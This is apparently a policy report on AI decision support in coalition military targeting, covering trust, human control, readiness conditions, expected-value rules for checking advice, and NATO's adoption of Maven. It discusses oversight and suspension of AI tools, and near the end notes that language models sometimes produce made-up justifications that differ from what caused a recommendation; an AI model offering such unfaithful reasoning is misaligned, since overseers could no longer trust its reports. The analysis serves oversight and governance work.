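Suppose the aircraft in this scenario are Dutch, the software flaw is an American secret, and a third country's intelligence service knows about the hospital link but has not shared it. The planner therefore cannot mark the link. The Dutch cannot examine the method their pilots' lives depend on, and no American planner can order them to accept a shorter outage.

Researchers have mostly studied teams within a single organisation, so the right-hand column below is largely inference from the obstacles that coalitions have met.

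| Requirement | Within one headquarters | What partners add |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement to work together | People accept the goal and warn the others before dropping out | A country needs a way to refuse one mission, early and openly, without leaving the operation |
| Visibility | Users can see the tool's data, condition and next step | Visibility must survive classification limits, so partners need some sign of what is missing |
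| Predictability | Users know how the tool behaves in given conditions | Partners need notice of updates, including changes made to suit another country's staff |
| Direction | Users can change the tool's priorities or stop it | Each country must keep control over the use of its own forces and data |
| Clear roles | Named people check, advise and approve | Each role needs a country as well as a name, and a rule for cases where national laws differ |
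| Common ground | Staff understand the goal and the situation in the same way | Languages and doctrines differ, so someone must confirm that partners have noticed and understood a change |
| Training | Users practise with the tool and see it fail | Those who receive the advice must train alongside those who run the system |

Visibility is probably the hardest of these to achieve. The National Academies committee pointed out that people may distrust an AI that performs well, because it acts on more information than they have. For example, a tool might advise against using a road because of an intercepted message, while a partner without access to the message sees only drone footage of an empty road. The partner could reasonably conclude that the tool is wrong, and better software would not help. A note saying that a secret source supports the advice would help, but sometimes even the source's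 existence is secret, and the partner must again rely on the adviser's word.

Directing the machine looks easier. Klein and colleagues describe "policies", rules that limit what a machine may do and that people can change without rewriting its code. National caveats could be written as policies. The Netherlands might set a rule that the tool never offers Dutch aircraft for targets in towns, and update the rule itself when its parliament changes the caveat.

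Countries would still have to agree on what the rules mean. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, researchers in NATO's Science and Technology Organization found broad agreement that people must keep meaningful control, but differing views of what this involves in practice. One government might require a person to approve every strike while another might accept a person setting the limits beforehand, so a setting labelled "human control required" would mislead one of them.

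The agreement to work together may also be weaker than it looks. The National Academies committee noted that most research on trust assumes a shared goal. It also distinguished coordination, which concerns the timing and arrangement of joint decisions, from cooperation, in which someone gives up a benefit for the group. Software can help a lot with coordination, for example by scheduling tankers, but it cannot decide that a government should risk a secret source so that an ally can check a target. A government that takes this risk probably also gains trust, because people trust those who have made sacrifices to help them.

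Whether partners use what they receive also depends on trust. *Technology and Trust*, from NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), stresses a US definition of interoperability as the ability to provide services to other forces and accept services from them. Engineers can confirm that a target list has arrived in the right format, but a pilot who has never seen the tool at work may still not accept the list. A Royal Australian Air Force summary of a coalition trial of AI planning lists trust and shared command processes among the benefits of testing with partners. Recipients could learn a lot from a short exercise in which they get ten recommendations, two of them wrong, and decide which to question.

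Coordination takes time, and Klein and colleagues include limiting the time and effort it requires among their ten challenges. If every pair of headquarters kept each other informed directly, five headquarters would need 10 links and ten would need 45. With a common platform, each headquarters needs only one link. That is a good reason to share a tool like Maven, though the brigade commander's telephone call suggests that some direct links will still be necessary.

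### Organisation, command and culture

In *Trust in AI*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that commanders need to trust a system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, as well as the organisation around it. They consider the organisation the most difficult of these and arguably the most critical.

Balis and O'Neill argue that AI can filter the information that reaches a commander without showing what it has left out. Someone who approves every decision may therefore have less control than the procedure suggests, and adding more approvals won't fix this. They recommend that armed forces instead change how they staff headquarters, make decisions, and train and promote officers. Today's forces, they note, are still organised much like the professional armies that followed Napoleon.

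Command culture is part of the problem. British doctrine still quotes T. E. Lawrence's comparison of a general's irrational insight to a kingfisher flashing across a pool. Officers who have learned to admire such intuition may resent a machine that reaches good answers in ways no human would. Balis and O'Neill want commanders to know enough about the machine to work with it and challenge it.

The argument draws on published research, an earlier report by the defence technology company QinetiQ, and interviews that ended in February 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. Military failures before and since mostly support it. In three cases, the organisation had weakened the people best placed to raise doubts: the Patriot crews had learned to trust their system without question, the Dutch official who could veto the Hawija strike had no military lawyer present, and the US team that checked for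 civilian harm had shrunk to almost nothing before Minab.

Despite their scepticism about human control, more of it is worth having when the people exercising it have the time and information to find a mistake. Another signature on the Minab target list might have changed nothing, but another person comparing satellite images could have saved the school. A well-run headquarters also cannot make up for a model that was not trained on data from the local terrain.

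Coalitions face a further difficulty because nobody is in charge of the whole organisation. A British general can encourage junior officers to contradict the software, but cannot change how foreign officers were treated at home when they contradicted a superior. NATO C2COE's *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026) calls cultural adaptation essential, but each member state would have to adapt its own forces. National law also limits how fluid roles can be. A Canadian captain may understand a target best, but that does not give the captain authority over a Dutch aircraft.

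### Humans as handlers

When a system is too complex for anyone to fully explain, Wood (2026) proposes in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that soldiers should work with it much as a handler works with a military dog. Handlers cannot see into a dog's mind, but they learn when it is likely to misbehave. Wood argues that this kind of trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency, and notes that pet owners often trust an animal more than an animal psychologist would.

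The proposal covers the whole life of the system. Future handlers would be present while engineers train it. They would learn what data it was trained on and try to trick it into making mistakes. In the field, they would decide when it was safe to use and answer for the result. Afterwards, they would help technicians with repairs and have a say in any retraining. Wood compares buying a finished system to buying a trained dog, which won't necessarily obey its new owner.

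XVIII Airborne Corps came close to this with Maven, because its soldiers worked beside the engineers and learned when to switch the algorithms off. Most NATO users received Maven as a finished product, without that experience.

Wood recognises limits to the comparison. Networked software can repeat an error on many machines at once, whereas a frightened dog's mistake is confined to one place. Handlers may also become too attached to their robots. One bomb disposal soldier reportedly ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover one. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the software, which can move to a new robot when the old one is destroyed.

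A bigger problem for decision support is that familiarity depends on feedback. A handler sees at once when a dog runs the wrong way, but a targeting tool's mistakes can stay hidden for years. Months of apparently successful use could therefore make an officer more confident without improving the officer's instincts. Wood's approach seems best suited to systems whose mistakes are visible, such as a reconnaissance drone, and to exercises whose organisers know the right answers. Wood calls the approach a sketch, and nobody seems to have tested it in a headquarters.

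Coalition staff also change jobs too often to work with one tool for long. Suppose an officer on a six-month posting needs two months to get to know a tool, and another month after a major update halfway through. That officer would be familiar with the tool for only half of the posting. Klein and colleagues observe that bureaucracies with high turnover use explicit procedures to make up for missing experience, and a headquarters could do the same. A departing handler could leave a log of failures and a set of old problems that the tool got wrong, for the successor to work through before taking over. A few permanent civilian handlers would help too. But Klein and colleagues doubt that explicit procedures alone would be enough, and a log written before an update describes only the old version of the software.

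Wood also expects the arrangement to make responsibility clear, since the handler answers for what the system does. That is plausible when the handler is a soldier who releases a drone. But when an American handler vouches for a recommendation and a Dutch pilot acts on it, the Netherlands still has to answer for its own strike. It would need either a Dutch handler who knows the tool or an agreement that lets Dutch officers question the American handler.

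### Is "team" the right word?

JAPCC's *Advancing Human–Machine Teaming* (2025) describes people and intelligent systems as "cognitive teammates". One objection is that software is a tool, because it has no intentions, cannot commit to a goal and cannot answer for a death. Balis and O'Neill report that some critics similarly object to using the word "trust" for a system without moral agency, and that one argues AI should be engineered so that humans can be held accountable for its failures.

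In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into a Basic Compact, and that future machines might at best join a team as a young child or a novice does. Part of that assessment is now outdated, because language models can discuss a plan in ordinary language and respond to objections, though they still have nothing to lose if the plan fails.

Defenders of the word can reply that it describes how the work is arranged and implies nothing about the machine's inner life. In the air defence example, the planner's next step depended on the AI's last answer, and the AI's next answer depended on the planner's last step. Someone who thinks of the AI as a simple tool may not ask how it will signal trouble or how a person can redirect it halfway through a task. "Team player" is therefore a useful standard for designers, and Christoffersen and Woods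 defined it specifically enough for engineers to test.

Wood goes further, but less convincingly, and says that handlers should view AI systems as teammates whether or not the systems are really agents, because treating something unpredictable as a simple tool is risky. A pilot can be wary of an unreliable engine without regarding it as a colleague, and the soldier who ran through gunfire for a robot shows that viewing machines as teammates is also dangerous. People might also trust a teammate's work when they should check it.

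The word "team" does the most harm in accounts of who made a decision. If an ally hears that "the human-machine team" approved a target, it cannot tell whether an analyst studied the images or only accepted a ranking. The ally would learn more from the name and nationality of the officer responsible and a list of what that officer checked.

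## When is a system ready to be introduced, and what does NATO's use of Maven show?

A headquarters can reasonably introduce an AI tool once the people who supply its data, act on its advice and are accountable for the result have agreed on what it is for, how they will know if it fails, and who can stop it. Readiness depends on the task, so the same software may be ready to schedule tankers long before it is ready to recommend targets. NATO introduced Maven quickly and clearly met one important condition, security accreditation, but it has published too little to show whether it met most of the others.

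### Eight conditions

The most practical advice for commanders comes from *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a CSET study by Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025). They advise commanders to examine a tool's scope, its data and how people interact with it. They also recommend that commanders set criteria for when to use the tool, qualify its operators, certify units repeatedly, appoint a "responsible AI officer" in each unit, and document incidents. All five measures concern people and organisations, because the researchers assume that military AI will continue to have faults that engineers cannot remove.

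CSET wrote this guidance mainly for a commander within one armed force, and a coalition needs more. The table below lists eight conditions in an order a headquarters could follow. No armed force has published this list or this order. Parts marked "inferred" follow from failures such as Hawija and Minab, or from logic, rather than from published guidance or policy.

| Condition | In practice | Basis |
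|---|---|---|
| 1. Bounded task | The commander states what the tool is for, who may use it, where and for how long | 2025 guidance |
| 2. Permitted data | The data suit the task, and each owner has agreed to this use | Guidance on quality; NATO practice on owners' consent |
| 3. Tests that partners accept | Each country sees results for conditions like its own | Guidance on varied testing; partners' acceptance inferred |
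| 4. Accreditation | A security board approves the system for the classified network | NATO and national policy |
| 5. Trained users | Operators pass an examination; people who receive the advice practise too | Guidance on operators; recipients inferred |
| 6. Assigned responsibility | One named officer answers for the tool and another for each strike | Guidance on the tool; a policy proposal on strikes |
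| 7. Fallback | Staff can do the essential work without the tool, and rehearse it | Inferred from the guidance that use must be reversible |
| 8. Incident reporting and suspension | Users report errors, and someone can stop the tool at once | Guidance on reporting; each partner's power to suspend inferred |

The order matters because nobody can choose sensible test problems before the task is fixed, and trainers need to know how the system failed its tests so they can cover those failures in training. Accreditation can run alongside the other steps, since it is often the slowest.

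A system's task needs limits on what the system will do and where it will be used. Probasco and colleagues contrast software that reviews documents for release to allies with an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, drafts plans and sends orders to drones. People are likely to use the second kind in ways no one has tested. A model that has learned to spot flooded buildings in Houston may also do badly in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different.

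Predictions about people deserve extra suspicion. Engineers can test a program that calculates where a ballistic missile will land, because the missile follows known physical laws. No such laws exist for what an enemy general will do next, and some uncertainty about the general's actions would remain even with perfect data.

Commanders can also allow a system to do less than it is capable of. The US Navy's Close-in Weapons System, a ship's last defence against incoming missiles, can fire by itself, but crews enable automatic firing only under strict conditions and by a well-known procedure. CSET recommends similar limits for decision support.

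Responsibility needs to be split between two roles. The responsible AI officer would resemble a unit's weapons safety officer, who knows the equipment's faults, advises users and reports mishaps to a higher authority. Because that officer isn't accountable for individual strikes, Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want a specific person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target.

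Fallback, the ability to work without the tool, is the easiest condition to neglect. Even a commander with the legal authority to switch off a tool cannot do so in practice if the staff who used to do the work have gone. If 20 people using Maven really do the work of 2,000, they could do only a small part of it by hand, and the commander should decide in advance which part.

CSET recommends a central, searchable collection of incident reports and suggests publishing some of them. One reason is that a malfunction could look like an attack, and countries used to exchanging such reports could explain it faster. After Minab, Central Command held on to the first version of an inquiry into its own strike. A unit's AI officer should therefore be able to report outside the unit's own command. Partners should also agree beforehand on what triggers a suspension, for example the system labeling two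 civilian buildings as military within a month, because after a failure each will be tempted to argue about whether it was serious enough.

The guidance is still only expert advice. It sets no error rate at which a commander should stop using a tool, and nobody seems to have compared units that follow it with units that don't.

### From staff work to targeting

Training, in CSET's view, should begin with study and experiments in safe settings and build quickly from there. The same idea suggests a sequence for introducing the tool itself:

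1. **Staff work that is easy to check.** The tool sorts reports or cleans data, and a mistake costs somebody an hour.
2. **Planning support.** It proposes tanker schedules or supply routes, which a planner verifies before anyone issues orders.
3. **Shared analysis.** It helps several countries build a common picture or compare courses of action.
4. **Targeting in parallel.** It recommends targets while the existing process makes the decisions, and staff compare the two.
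5. **Targeting within limits.** People act on its recommendations in the conditions where it did well, such as vehicles in open country.

A tool should move down this list only after meeting the eight conditions for the next stage, and move back up when conditions change.

Some of NATO's uses fit the early stages. *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research* (Gustave, 2026), a conference presentation, describes software that helps build a picture of enemy forces for wargames by reading intelligence reports and proposing links between people, places and equipment. Another application cleans readiness data from 32 countries so that a commander can see which forces are available for a plan.

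But staff work can still cause harm if its output is reused elsewhere. If the software wrongly places an enemy unit in a village, the error might do no harm in a wargame but a great deal if somebody copies it into a target file. Safety also depends on the user. CSET gives the example of a language model that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer. The same model would be unsafe for a senior commander who lacks the background to spot what it left out.

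Success at one stage is also weak evidence for the next. A tool that summarises reports well may use a different model to recognise vehicles. Users who think well of the tool may trust the new function before they have any reason to. Testers should therefore assess the tool's performance afresh at each stage.

XVIII Airborne Corps began with one of the more dangerous tasks, artillery targeting, but fired at practice targets. This was arguably safer than using the software for routine work on a live target list. A headquarters has to consider the setting as well as the task, and it can use exercises to try dangerous tasks in a safe setting.

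### When to check the machine's advice

Users can't check everything, so they need some way to choose. Let *p* be the probability that a piece of advice is wrong, *h* the harm if someone acts on the error, *d* the chance that a check catches it, and *c* the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile when

p × h × d > c

This rule is ordinary expected-value reasoning, and no doctrine prescribes it. Suppose a tool is wrong 3 percent of the time and each error does 1,000 units of harm. A check catches 80 percent of errors, but the work and delay it adds are equivalent to 10 units of harm. Checking prevents an expected 0.03 × 1,000 × 0.8 = 24 units of harm, which is more than 10, so the planner should check.

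Time pressure can reverse the result, because a hurried check catches fewer errors and a slow one does more harm if the target is about to move.

| Situation | p | h | d | Expected benefit | Cost | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time | 3% | 1,000 | 80% | 24 | 10 | Yes |
| Hurried check | 3% | 1,000 | 20% | 6 | 10 | No |
| Thorough check, but delay is costly | 3% | 1,000 | 80% | 24 | 40 | No |
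| Hurried check after a warning from the system | 15% | 1,000 | 20% | 30 | 10 | Yes |
| Routine staff work | 3% | 10 | 80% | 0.24 | 10 | No |

The rule also gives a break-even error rate, c / (h × d), below which a user can skip the check. That rate is 1.25 percent when the user has enough time and 5 percent when the user is rushed. A rushed officer who stops checking a tool with a 3 percent error rate may therefore be reasoning correctly about the check and still be doing something dangerous.

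If the tool's advice is not worth checking, an officer may wrongly conclude that it is safe to act on, when rejecting it is also an option. Suppose acting on the advice brings an average gain of 20 units before subtracting the harm from errors.

| Choice | With enough time | In a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Act without checking | 20 − 30 = −10 | 20 − 30 = −10 |
| Check, then act | 20 − 6 − 10 = +4 | 20 − 24 − 10 = −14 |
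| Do not act | 0 | 0 |

The best choice is to check and then act, or to leave the target alone if there isn't enough time to check. Acting without checking would make sense only if the gain were larger, say 50 because the target was about to fire on friendly troops.

The calculation is harder in a coalition because the country that does the check may not be the one that suffers the harm. Suppose an American headquarters would do the checking, and 900 of the 1,000 units of harm would fall on the Netherlands, whose pilot drops the bomb. If the American staff counted only their own country's share, they would see a benefit of 2.4 and skip the check. The benefit to the Dutch would be 21.6, more than enough to justify it. A coalition should count harm to every member and to civilians, or let the country that would suffer the harm demand the check.

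The rule requires accurate inputs, and *p* is the hardest to estimate for a new tool. A cautious planner could use the upper bound from testing instead of the observed error rate. After 60 trials without an error, that bound is 5 percent, which raises the benefit of a thorough check from 24 to 40. New tools therefore need more checking, even if they have never failed.

The arithmetic also does not override the legal duty to verify targets. The rule is most useful for deciding how to allocate limited time for checks beyond those required by law.

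### How NATO adopted Maven

In April 2025 NATO's operational headquarters committed to Maven and said it would start using the system within 30 days, according to Breaking Defense. CSET's study of coalition operations found that initial security accreditation took six months and full approval a year. Staff were therefore due to start using Maven before it had even initial accreditation. They may have worked on other networks or with temporary permission, but NATO has not explained which.

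NATO then used Maven in Exercise Steadfast Duel 2025. The Joint Warfare Centre, NATO's training headquarters in Norway, called this a "crucial step" towards full operational capability. The centre's exercise teams attended a Maven demonstration and training event in January 2026 (Joint Warfare Centre, 2026). An admiral told Janes that by March the command in Brunssum, in the Netherlands, already had the system, and that the command in Norfolk, Virginia, expected it in April or May.

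By mid-2026 the task force had connected 15 other systems to Maven, and staff had built about 50 applications on it. The task force's director, Colonel Arnel David, expected "hundreds of builders" by the end of the year, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*.

Reports disagree about what NATO achieved. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* gives 22 June 2026 as the date of full operational capability. Five months later, Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reported that Maven had reached "initial operating capability" earlier in the year. A system normally has initial capability when some of its intended users can operate it, and full capability when all of them can and have the support they need.

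NATO's own wording largely settles the question of readiness. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), which republished the headquarters' statement, reports that Maven reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June. Four days later, the agency that runs NATO's networks confirmed in a letter that the system met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which had ordered it. The statement adds that the milestone prepares the way for further introduction in subordinate headquarters.

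So by June the software did what its first customer had asked for, but NATO had not finished introducing it. Journalists who wrote "full operational capability" dropped the word "technical". Forces News may have meant an earlier milestone or used the wrong term for the June one. Either way, its description of a system that NATO was still expanding in November is compatible with the official statement.

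The claim that all 32 members have access, also from Forces News, needs a similar qualification, because access through a NATO headquarters is different from adopting Maven for a country's own forces. Poland chose to adopt it for its own forces in November, according to Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026). France and Germany opted out, according to Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, and France has built its own system, Arcadia. French and German officers on NATO staffs can presumably still use the alliance's version.

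David told Forces News that senior commanders understood the need for such tools, and that the obstacle was the "frozen middle", colleagues of similar rank who would rather "stick with the PowerPoint". Their reluctance may be habit, but these officers also have to vouch for the output in front of a commander, so some of it may be the caution one would want from an adviser. David's job is to promote the system, and nobody has published a survey of the sceptics. One way to tell habit from caution would be to let the sceptics choose the test problems and see whether good results change their minds.

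Some of the doubters are outside the middle ranks. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, warned against adopting Maven "blindly". AFCEA notes that the Dutch House of Representatives has called for an alternative to Palantir's products within two years. These objections concern the supplier and would remain even if every colonel in the alliance came to trust the software.

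### Which conditions did NATO meet?

| Condition | What NATO has made public | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | Permission to use the system "for everything"; single applications may have narrower limits | Not shown |
| Permitted data | Software enforces the limits that owners attach to their data | Largely, by officials' account |
| Tests that partners accept | A year of testing and several exercises, but no results | Partly |
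| Accreditation | Full approval for the classified network | Yes |
| Trained users | Instructors, demonstrations and online courses, but no qualification standard | Partly |
| Assigned responsibility | Principles and a review board, but no named post that answers for a wrong recommendation | Not shown |
| Fallback | NATO controls the servers and updates, but has not described how staff would work without Maven | Not shown |
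| Incident reporting and suspension | A general principle, but no published procedure | Not shown |

Conditions marked "not shown" may still be met, since NATO may have classified procedures for all of them. But a member country's parliament or a junior partner in an operation often has to judge from much the same evidence used here.

Data permission has the second-best evidence, after accreditation. In AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, gives the example of a commercial image that a country has marked "not for targeting". Staff can attach that restriction to the image, and the software then keeps the image out of targeting workflows. This is better than relying on an officer to remember the restriction. A good test would be whether the restriction also applies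 to information taken from the image. If a model finds a vehicle in the image and writes its position into a report, the report should carry the same restriction.

Accreditation does not show that a system gives good advice, because a security board judges whether it protects secrets. Officers can build new applications on Maven in days or weeks, so one approval may cover many tools whose accuracy nobody has tested. Testing each of the first 50 applications on only 60 problems would take 3,000 problems.

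The exercises also provide less evidence than one might expect from their number. According to the Joint Warfare Centre's commander, Maven automated the writing of the exercise script and the responses of the opposing force in Steadfast Deterrence 2026. This is evidence that Maven helped to run an exercise, but NATO has not published results on whether it improved the decisions of the headquarters being trained.

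Maven also has few people to support its users. AFCEA reports a task force of eight for more than 10,000 users, or about 1,250 users per person. The team plans to double in size, but David plans to retire in early 2027. Headquarters will need their own people who know the tool's faults, the role CSET proposes for responsible AI officers.

A Palantir executive said in October that neither the company nor the American government could switch off NATO's Maven, according to Fox and Lion. If so, NATO has less to fear from its supplier. But the assurance doesn't cover a cyberattack or a fault that makes NATO want to stop using the system, and in either case staff would need another way to work.

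### Does trust have to come from use?

David's answer to the interoperability problem is to stop talking and get into the field, "breaking things and playing with things and connecting things". There is a good case for this. Lubecke points to an older effort to connect allied networks, which began in Afghanistan and has made slow, hard progress for a decade. People rarely learn from documents when to doubt a tool. The soldiers of XVIII Airborne Corps learned how weather affected their algorithm by using it and seeing it fail.

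The opposing worry is that people will come to depend on a tool before anyone has built the safeguards. *AI on the Frontline*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, warns that adoption is moving faster than doctrine, training and oversight. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how this dependence could reinforce itself. As the system improves, operators hand more of their reasoning to it and their own skills fade. They then become less able to judge its advice, which gives them more reason to defer to it.

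Institutions can become dependent too. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the Pentagon decided in March 2026 to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it stable long-term funding. This funding pays for testing and training as well as software, but it also makes the system harder to abandon, because budgets, careers and other programmes come to depend on it.

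The two views conflict less if one distinguishes using a tool from relying on it. A staff can use a tool every day in exercises, or alongside its existing process, without relying on it for a real decision. The Atlantic Council wants servicemembers to develop "earned confidence", and this kind of use would let them earn it. The staff would have to do double work for some months, which a headquarters at war may be unable to do, and that is a reason to start in peacetime.

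A commander can also measure a headquarters' dependence on the tool by switching it off for a day every few months. Suppose the staff needed ten hours to prepare a target list by hand when the tool arrived. If they still need about ten hours and the lists are as good as before, they have kept their skills. If they need 20 hours, or nobody remembers how to do it, the headquarters has become dependent on the tool, regardless of its procedures.

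NATO's sequence of exercises, accreditation and wider release looks sensible from this point of view. Critics of the alliance have a stronger case about the planned expansion. NATO expects to extend Maven beyond Allied Command Operations and greatly increase the number of people who build software on it, but it hasn't explained how users would report a serious error or who would then suspend the application. Those arrangements are much easier to make for 10,000 users than for several times as many.

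### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

The main American policy on military autonomy does not cover most decision support. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It covers a drone that chooses its own target but not software that recommends the same target to the crew of an ordinary aircraft, even though the crew may have no better way of checking the choice.

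Rosen and Anderson-Samways reject the usual justification, that a person still decides, because the system has already shaped what that person sees. Balis and O'Neill doubt the value of extra approvals for much the same reason.

The law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement apply whatever software a commander uses. But decision support has no testing and approval requirement of its own, comparable to the one for autonomous weapons.

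The US government has been rewriting the policy, with speed as a main aim. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president told the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers. He also required robust, controllable systems and clear lines of accountability, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Pentagon had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and must now review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. That deadline fell on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have publicly announced a new version.

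Some lawmakers fear that the update will weaken testing without closing the gap. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a former Marine, wrote to the defense secretary about the risks to American forces, allies and partners if the update shortened testing or limited human judgement (Gallego, 2026). He also asked how the Pentagon would guard against the risks of using AI decision support's targeting recommendations, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

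Congress has considered closing the gap by law. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one analyst called this a "big change". A Senate version is more detailed, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described its path through Congress as uncertain.

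These proposals differ over which software should need review. CSIS argues for treating the whole software chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. This would cover Maven's target recommendations, but if officials applied it broadly, they might also have to review maps and tanker schedules, and testers would spend their time on tools that rarely hurt anyone. A narrower rule would require review only for software that nominates targets or ranks ways to strike them. It would miss some dangerous staff work, such as maintaining target records, so those records would need separate checks.

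The proposed remedies also have limits. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. American doctrine divides that cycle into six phases, so reviewing 1,000 targets for five minutes each per phase would take 500 hours. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to keep records of a model's written reasoning. These would help an inquiry by showing what users read, but the written reasoning may differ from what caused the recommendation. Probasco and colleagues warn that language models sometimes make up justifications that match what users expect.

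American targeting doctrine may be moving in the opposite direction. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had approved a revised version in April but had not published it. According to a secondhand account in SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, commanders would in some cases supervise strikes that AI initiates and could veto them, instead of approving each one beforehand. Without the text, it is hard to know how widely this applies.

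The difference between requiring approval and allowing only a veto matters most when people are overloaded. Suppose a system recommends 100 strikes and an officer has time to check 40. If each strike needs approval, the other 60 lapse. If the officer has only a veto, the other 60 go ahead, and with an error rate of 3 percent, about two of them will be wrong. An ally should therefore ask what happens when the responsible officer does nothing.

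Britain's rules are built around AI in general rather than weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence has a policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, that applies across defence, and an ethics advisory panel that dates from 2021. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the work of its senior officers responsible for AI. This approach is closer to what CSET recommends and leaves less room to exempt a tool on the grounds that it only gives advice. The ministry's report is not independent evidence of whether the approach makes British officers more careful.

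Gustave lists NATO's six principles of responsible use, along with a Data and AI Review Board and a framework for certification. The principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. NATO's definition of governability includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This provides a basis in alliance policy for suspending a system, but it doesn't specify whom a duty officer should call to do so.

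In a coalition strike, these rules would apply side by side. An American analyst could accept a target from Maven, a step outside the scope of Directive 3000.09. The target could then pass through a NATO headquarters that follows the six principles to a British pilot whose ministry applies JSP 936. Each country might follow its own rules while assuming that another had tested the recommendation. The partners should write down before the operation which of them tested it.
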